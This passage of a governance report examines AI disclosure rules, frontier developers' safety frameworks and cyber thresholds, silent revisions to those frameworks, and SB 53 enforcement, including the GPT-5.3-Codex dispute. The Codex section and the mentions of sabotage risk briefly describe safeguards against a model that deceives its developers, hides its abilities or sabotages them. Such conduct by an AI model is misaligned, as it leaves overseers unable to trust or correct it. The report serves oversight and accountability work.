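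SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the need for new rules. He argued that existing ones already require companies to disclose AI's effects when they are material, and warned against prescriptive requirements for every "new thing". Under his approach, disclosure depends on the meaning of "material" rather than "AI". American courts have defined information as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company applies that test first, but a court can disagree later. Lawyers cited by Schuman (2025), in *The devil of proposed SEC AI disclosure rule is in the details*, said the proposal technically wouldn't require companies to report anything they didn't already have to report.

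The D&O Diary supported a published definition but faulted the committee for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of AI, including AI used by others. Its example was a lawsuit in which Reddit's shareholders alleged that the company had played down the harm to its business from Google's AI, and a definition of what Reddit meant by its own AI would not have helped them.

### What companies currently write about AI

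The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. This rise came without any SEC definition or AI-specific rule. The figures don't measure how informative the disclosures were.

Sherman and Lewin (2025), in *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*, give examples of AI warnings from annual reports. The oil refiner Marathon Petroleum listed "advanced artificial intelligence cyberattacks" among the threats to its systems, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that criminals' use of AI might make attacks more frequent and severe. Each company could have used the other's warning without saying anything false. Defining AI would improve these warnings very little, because they lack detail about how exposed each company is.

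By contrast, companies' announcements about AI are mostly positive. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined over 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events between their regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. Some companies may have had good news to report, but Strauss and colleagues conclude that investors lack the information they need. They recommend that the SEC clarify what makes an AI risk "material" and create a dedicated filing item for AI incidents. Clarifying "material" would define the word that determines whether a company has to disclose anything, whereas the committee concentrated on the term "AI".

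The SEC can already punish the crudest misuse of the term "AI". In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used clients' data in its AI models when it had no such capability, so the SEC could show the claim was false without a precise definition of AI. An adviser that called an old statistical model "AI" would be much harder to catch. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC enforcement lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly.

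Since the vote, the SEC's broader programme has moved away from prescriptive disclosure. In January 2026, Atkins asked for comments on focusing the SEC's main rules for non-financial disclosure on material information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). By November, SEC staff were conducting what A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes as an apparent line-by-line review to remove immaterial and prescriptive requirements. According to Governance Intelligence's *SEC's proposed Regulation S-K reform ignores growing material risks*, the shareholder group As You Sow objects to a shift towards disclosing what each company considers material, saying this could make companies harder to compare.

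Some companies may publish a definition anyway. JD Supra's *AI Disclosures Under the Spotlight* advises them to say whether "AI" means machine learning, predictive models or something else. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit group, proposes a voluntary approach covering companies' suppliers and customers as well as their own operations. A company that publishes a definition gives investors a statement they can question, but a rival that has relabelled its old software as AI has little reason to do the same.

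## How do AI developers define adequate safety, and can outsiders compare them?

AI developers already publish many of their own definitions. Cyberattack capability is a good basis for comparing them, because every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names it as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A reader who compares five developers' documents can learn a fair amount about what each company fears, but much less about how much risk each would accept.

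### Five cyber thresholds

The documents differ in age. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. But according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI was still rating models "Critical" on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that looks for security flaws.

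Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* took effect on 30 June 2026. Meta's wording comes from its February 2025 framework, as quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison.

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said it would keep its older policy as a voluntary one. Version 3.0 of the older policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026.

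| Developer and date | Cyber threshold | What it triggers | Test of whether safeguards are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | High: stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
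| Anthropic, December 2025 | Tiers for cyber offence, which the announcement does not define | Mitigations, which the announcement does not specify | Absent from the announcement |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | A recommended level of protection for the model's weights, and a safety case before release | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" |
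| Meta, February 2025 | Critical: would uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe. High and moderate: degrees of help towards one | Critical: a halt to development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk. High: no release yet | Mitigations bring the risk down to moderate |
| xAI, June 2026 | None stated, although xAI refers to "risk tiers" | Refusal training, filters and monitoring, with no link to a stated tier | Risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin |

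A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, a level of protection designed to defend against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

OpenAI's thresholds are the easiest to test. A team can build a well-defended network and see whether the model gets in, although two teams might build quite different networks and call both "reasonably hardened". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* words the High level differently from the framework, as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that automated noisy attacks on reasonably hardened targets, using only known flaws, would be High under the framework but perhaps not under this description.

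To judge whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's threshold, someone has to test it and also forecast who would use it, how often they would succeed and how quickly defenders would respond.

### How the same model could get different verdicts

Suppose a new model can break into a mid-sized company's reasonably well-defended network from start to finish without human guidance. Suppose also that a rival has already released a similar model, and security teams are using both to find and fix flaws faster.

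OpenAI should class the new model as High. Google DeepMind's analysts could reasonably conclude that it stays below the threshold if they expected the faster repairs to limit the damage. Meta's answer would depend on the word "uniquely". If attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model, the new one doesn't uniquely enable the attack, so it might not be critical even if the attack could end in catastrophe.

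A reader can't work out xAI's verdict. xAI writes that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in finding targets and developing attacks, but it doesn't connect that statement to a tier.

The order in which developers release models can also change how a model is judged. Under Meta's wording, the first developer to build such a model might have to stop, while the second could continue. Google DeepMind's threshold instead assumes a baseline without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't change whether a model has reached it. But when Google DeepMind judges whether its safeguards are enough, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI's framework has a section on "marginal risk", and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

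This is partly reasonable, because withholding a tool protects few people if attackers can already download a similar one. But each company may then treat the least careful company as its baseline. Google DeepMind writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them.

### Who decides that safeguards are enough

In each framework whose test appears in the table, the company makes the final judgement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company "may" review such determinations with the group, which leaves open whether it always does.

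Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It lists factors it may consider, such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried similar attacks. A critic can ask for evidence on each factor, but the list doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough or what result would make Google DeepMind refuse a release.

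### Does a number make the promise more informative?

xAI used to set numerical limits. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, the company promised to deploy a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie. It also promised that a model would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The version of June 2026 has neither limit.

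The MASK limit is precise but weak. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass, and xAI did not explain why the risk of losing control of a model becomes unacceptable at 50%. But because xAI gave a number instead of promising to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", readers could see how lax the limit was and object to it. MASK is also public, so outsiders with access to a model could check the result.

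The limit of one in 20 is more closely connected to a serious harm, but xAI used an internal set of questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The limit also gives less protection than it seems to. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions, and each rewording of a question has an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, somebody who tries 20 rewordings has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the chances may not be independent, since a good filter might block every version of the same question, but outsiders couldn't tell that from the published figure.

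xAI set no number for cyberattacks. It listed Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, among its tests, but did not say what score would worry it. It relied mainly on training models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional.

A Cybench limit would not have stayed useful for long. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. If xAI had promised stronger safeguards at 30 tasks out of 40, reaching that score would have been a clear warning once. After that, two models could both score 40 even if one was far more dangerous. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's warning that models are mastering, within months, tests that their designers expected to stay difficult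 for years.

A developer with a numerical threshold has to keep choosing new tests, and each time it could pick an easy one. xAI reserved the right to revise its list of benchmarks. It also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Readers could see xAI's exact thresholds but could not rely on the company to keep to them.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

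Some outside researchers have tried to make the frameworks comparable by scoring them all against the same criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

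For each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, the assessors gave a percentage score, quotations from the developer's framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A developer that disputes a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks they misread.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any developer achieved on each criterion and averaging those scores. The ceiling was 54%, so a company that matched the best score on every criterion would triple the median but still miss nearly half the marks.

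| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The area that includes risk tolerance had the lowest top score. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. On governance, seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

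These scores measure whether a company has made certain written commitments, not how dangerous its models are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assess how good the commitments are, that a company may not follow them, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph that its engineers ignore. Under a law such as SB 53, a careful company might delete a promise it was unsure of keeping, which would lower its score even if its conduct stayed the same.

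The criteria are also open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues took their ideal framework from a 2025 paper led by their co-author Siméon Campos. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI would choose different criteria or weights. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Some of the scores are also already out of date. At least four of the twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list of current frameworks have since replaced theirs. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which had the highest score, with version 3.0. Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Microsoft issued a new version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in February. xAI has replaced its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* twice. OpenAI still uses version 2, which is the version METR listed.

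The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. Its AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six domains and covers many safety practices outside the frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and xAI each received a D.

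An advantage of the index is that a company can't get a good grade simply by writing a good framework. But a single letter grade covers so many subjects that a reader can't tell whether a company has a vague cyber threshold, weak safeguards or a poor record in some other area. The quotations and reasoning behind SaferAI's scores show what a developer means by "adequate" better than either organisation's totals do.

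### Real disagreement or room to manoeuvre?

Developers can argue that their frameworks differ because nobody yet knows the right answer. Some of the differences do reflect real disagreement. Google DeepMind argues that automated defences would limit the damage if somebody stole a model that was good at cyberattacks, and that stronger security would therefore probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile. Somebody who expects attackers to keep the advantage for years can dispute that.

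The companies also differ on harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind sets an exploratory threshold for it. OpenAI publishes no tiers for this risk, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Both positions are informative to readers because each could turn out to be wrong.

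The language about acceptable risk is much less distinctive. In June 2026, xAI described how it judges remaining risk in two consecutive sentences, totaling 53 words, that also appear verbatim in OpenAI's document. The second sentence describes a review of "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI publishes tiers for three of its four categories, so a reader can partly see what that review involves, but xAI publishes none. The shared sentences are boilerplate, since they fit two companies with such different documents, though the match doesn't show who wrote them first.

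Uncertainty explains some of the vagueness. The Frontier Model Forum says setting thresholds for cyber risk can be challenging, and the best practices Stelling and colleagues found on analysing risk scored only 39%. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while understanding is still developing.

But uncertainty about AI doesn't justify vague governance, because a company can write down who can veto a release, or whether an internal auditor will check its work, without better science. At least some developers do this, which is why the governance ceiling is 75%, but the median is only 20%. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A developer that can't predict when it will need to pause could still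 promise to do so once its own experts find the risk unacceptable, so one that writes "may consider" instead probably wants to remain free not to pause.

### What developers added for SB 53

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

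On cyberattacks, the compliance framework appears to go beyond Anthropic's policy at the time. That policy treated cyber operations as a capability to investigate, with no required set of safeguards, while the framework includes cyber offence in its system of tiers. Anthropic says much of the rest of the framework builds on practices it had followed for years.

xAI responded within a single document. In December 2025 it printed the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote and wrote that its framework complied with the act. The June 2026 version takes much of its terminology from the EU Code of Practice and adds harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code names.

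Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the undated *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU Code calls for. The new document includes three tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. It also repeats SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying material changes.

OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the scale of California's law and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet its highest cyber tier matches the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold almost word for word, so OpenAI adopted a much lower threshold for severe harm without lowering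 the capability that puts a model in the top cyber tier.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also omits a requirement in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI halt development when a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. The newer document describes its tiers and gives examples, but doesn't attach safeguards to them. Instead, OpenAI promises generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, but only the *Frontier Governance Framework* is its designated framework under SB 53.

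Anthropic has divided its promises in a similar way. It supported the law partly because companies could no longer abandon their safety commitments quietly. But it has kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. Anthropic says the policy reflects what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

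## Can readers tell when a developer changes its definitions?

Anthropic's argument that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments depends on somebody noticing when a framework changes. A developer that can define a term can usually redefine it. For example, if a developer's framework counts a risk score of up to 6 as adequate and its next model scores 7, the developer can raise the limit to 8 before release and truthfully call the new model adequate. A reader who has only the new version of the framework will conclude that the developer followed its own rules.

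The higher limit might also be right, because the developer may have learned that a score of 7 is less dangerous than it had thought. To judge that, a reader needs to know that the limit moved, in which direction and why.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They must also publish and justify material modifications within 30 days. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that states how and why the framework changed.

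Neither set of rules requires the developer to identify each commitment that changed. A developer could probably satisfy SB 53 by writing that it had revised its cyber thresholds to reflect new evidence, without saying whether it had raised or lowered them. The rules also do not stop a developer from weakening a definition. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, considers this one of the three main gaps in current law.

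### Measuring silent changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers could learn about a framework revision from the developer's account of it. Zhu tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents, but Zhu could not retrieve three known versions.

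Some of the 43 files replaced an earlier file without a new version number. In early 2025, for example, Meta changed the scope of its framework but kept the label "1.1". The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

Zhu compared the old and new versions of each commitment in twelve revisions. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result.

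Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each material change. If the account made clear what had changed and in which direction, Zhu classed the change as announced. If it named only the commitment or the group it belonged to, the change was partly announced. If it gave no usable pointer at all, the change was silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

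Strict rate = (partly announced + silent changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision contained 32 material changes. Its announcement fully identified 8, partly identified 11 and omitted 13. The strict rate counts both the partly identified and the omitted changes, which gives (11 + 13) ÷ 32, or 75%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, which gives 13 ÷ 32, or 41%.

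| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
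| Meta 2, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions. They have no rate because xAI published no account of them, so readers had to compare the two texts to learn that xAI had removed its numerical limit on dishonesty.

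A longer explanation didn't necessarily identify more of the changes. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 changes unannounced or only partly announced. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Anthropic has also published redlines, which mark every edit, for five smaller revisions. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts of that revision fully identified only three.

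### Which changes go unannounced

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The 306 exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if one part became stricter and another looser. Without these mixed cases, the share falls to 70%.

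In the eight revisions with an account, developers did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, which counts partly announced changes as announced, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore mentioned the general subject of both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to make the direction clear for strengthenings.

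Google DeepMind's two revisions show the pattern most clearly. The company's accounts of them fully identified 11 of the 17 changes that strengthened commitments, but none of the 23 that weakened them. The April 2026 revision was still a clear improvement, since it strengthened more commitments than it weakened and had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions.

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases. The comparison is also a loose test of the law, because the sample contains Anthropic's voluntary policy and not its SB 53 framework, and because Naver is a South Korean company that the act may not cover. Without those two, the later rate is 66%, so there is still no sign that the duty to justify changes has made them easier to see.

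### How far to trust the figures

Zhu, the study's only author, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the first round of coding and for the checks on it, and made the final decisions. No other person coded the changes independently. The checks therefore mostly show whether different runs and models apply Zhu's rules in the same way, and don't show whether other people would agree with those rules.

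The coding is least reliable in separating announced from partly announced changes, a distinction on which the strict rate depends. Two other Claude models coded a sample of the changes. Their agreement with Zhu on announcement status was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers commonly require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about that distinction, though the two models' strict rates for the sample were only three and six percentage points below Zhu's. The models agreed with Zhu in 94% of cases on whether a change was silent, which the lenient rate measures. But the lenient rate had already fallen from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

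The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and it fell to 49% when Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework. Zhu did not compare AI developers with companies in other industries, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusual. Banks that revise their risk policies might do no better. The figures also don't show motive, since changelog writers may simply describe the changes they worked on and care about most.

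### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with one careless competitor.

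Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It also cited slow government action and security standards that no company could meet alone.

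The old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", wrote Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 (quoted by Gallagher). He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Any threshold that a firm defines itself has the same problem if crossing it has burdensome consequences.

One threshold shows how hard it is for outsiders to assess this. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold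 with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 when it moved the threshold, and version 3.0 requires regular risk reports on all its public models. Both facts weaken any suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was about to cross it. However, version 3.0 no longer requires the written case that the old threshold would have triggered.

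Anthropic was open about its largest change. The announcement doesn't use the word "pause", but Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up commitments that it might have to keep alone. The smaller changes were harder to find. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which at the time contained cyber operations. It removed that promise, and Zhu found no mention of the removal. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared without explanation. Anthropic had promised to record differences between versions in the policy's changelog, but for version 3.0 it described the policy there as a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the announcement.

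Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research group GovAI, disliked the revision at first but became more positive. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. A footnote in the old policy also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without similar ones, so the commitment to pause had always been weaker than many readers believed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the new policy but thought breaking commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

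### Google DeepMind removes a number

Google DeepMind's change was much smaller, and few readers would have found it without comparing the texts. In version 2.0 of its framework, the first threshold for AI research covered a model that "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 covers a model that "has been used" to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", so Zhu classed the change as partly announced.

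Suppose a model makes progress 2.2 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024. Under the old wording, a critic could argue that Google DeepMind had to treat the threshold as crossed. Under the new wording, the company can reply that 2.2 times isn't substantial, or that an earlier period is the right comparison. The new wording also lets it act sooner, at 1.5 times for example, so removing the number doesn't necessarily raise the threshold. The number was only an example, and under Zhu's rules a change to an example is normally immaterial.

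The removal of "can" is easier to classify. Under the old wording, a model could reach the threshold as soon as tests showed it was able to speed up AI development. Read literally, the new wording applies only after someone has used the model to do so, when it may be too late to prepare safeguards.

### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the change against the text. Under this duty, Google DeepMind would have had to write that it had removed the figure, the dates and the word "can" from its research threshold.

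There is a good case for letting frameworks change. Williams and Freund expect current ones to become inadequate as capabilities and risks grow, and don't want the industry to settle on one approach too early. But under a duty to list changes, a developer could still change anything. It would only have to write the list, which is little work for a company that already knows what it changed.

Anthropic's first major revision shows how a developer can change a rule and still let readers judge the change. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led to rushed tests. A sceptic could say that Anthropic loosened the deadline because it had missed it, while others might find the stated reason persuasive. Both can argue from the same facts because Anthropic published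 the old interval, the new one and the delay.

A list would still depend on which changes the developer considers material. Anthropic said its two main clarifications in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, whereas Zhu found that the revision as a whole weakened four commitments and added one. In one clarification, Anthropic specified that its research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is probably harder, since progress also depends on computing power.

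A redline would show changes that the developer left off its list, but it wouldn't show which edits matter, and for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0 it would mark nearly every line. A redline and a list of changes therefore work better together, and both require the old text to remain available. Anthropic's SB 53 framework has a changelog covering four versions, and its March 2026 entry records revised risk tiers in all four risk categories. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so a new reader could not check whether the tiers had become stricter or looser.

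A duty to list changes could also encourage vagueness, as a large fine for broken promises could. A developer that writes "twice the rate of 2020–2024" may later have to report that it weakened the figure. If it writes "substantially faster" instead, it may never need to change the wording, because it can interpret the phrase more loosely with each new model, and neither a list nor a redline would reveal the shift.

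## Can a developer be held to its own wording?

A developer that quietly reinterprets a phrase in its framework may have to defend the new reading in court, because California's SB 53 makes the framework legally binding.

### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and it prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks.

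The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception applies only to statements, so it doesn't excuse a developer that fails to follow its framework. Suppose a framework promises "independent testing" before release. The developer hires a testing firm that it partly owns, then announces that it has kept its promise. If a court decided that the firm was not independent, the developer would have broken its framework and could face a fine, even if its announcement was an honest and reasonable mistake.

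Fines apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. But the act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer released a model without a promised safeguard and left it available for 90 days, the maximum fine might be $1 million, or $90 million if each day counted as a separate violation.

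Only the California attorney general can sue for these penalties. This protects developers from lawsuits by competitors and campaigners over loose wording. But if the attorney general does nothing, a watchdog group that finds a clear breach can only publicise it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over these rules came within six weeks of their taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described a new coding model as the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but adopted the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the warning scores OpenAI had set on all three of its main cyber tests: professional-level hacking challenges, attacks on web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had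 fallen short on at least one. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

As Nolan (2026) summarises in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, a High cyber rating under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is supposed to trigger stronger security and safeguards against misuse. OpenAI must also help other security teams defend themselves, and it must have safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model heavily inside the company. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions.

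The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards and so might have broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It said its tests and its experts' judgement had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

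Midas's reading fits the clause better, at least as Nolan summarises it. The duty follows from a High rating and heavy internal use, and the summary includes no further condition about autonomy. OpenAI's system card also gives Midas some support, because it describes "the safeguards associated with High cybersecurity capability" as a necessary precaution for this model, with no exception in that passage.

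OpenAI's reading does fit the clause's purpose. A model that loses track of its task after an hour has fewer chances to sabotage its developer than one that can work alone for days. But if the duty depends on long-range autonomy, readers need to know how much autonomy counts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on tests it treated as proxies. The same system card describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks" and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". OpenAI may have meant something more demanding by long-range autonomy, but a reader couldn't tell what level it required.

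OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the proxy tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would have needed to rule out long-range autonomy before skipping the safeguards. Midas argued that OpenAI could not rule it out, since its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

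None of this establishes that OpenAI broke the law. The safeguards concern large-scale internal use, and a public release doesn't prove that OpenAI was already using the model that way. It probably was, since software companies tend to use their own coding tools, but the attorney general would have to show it.

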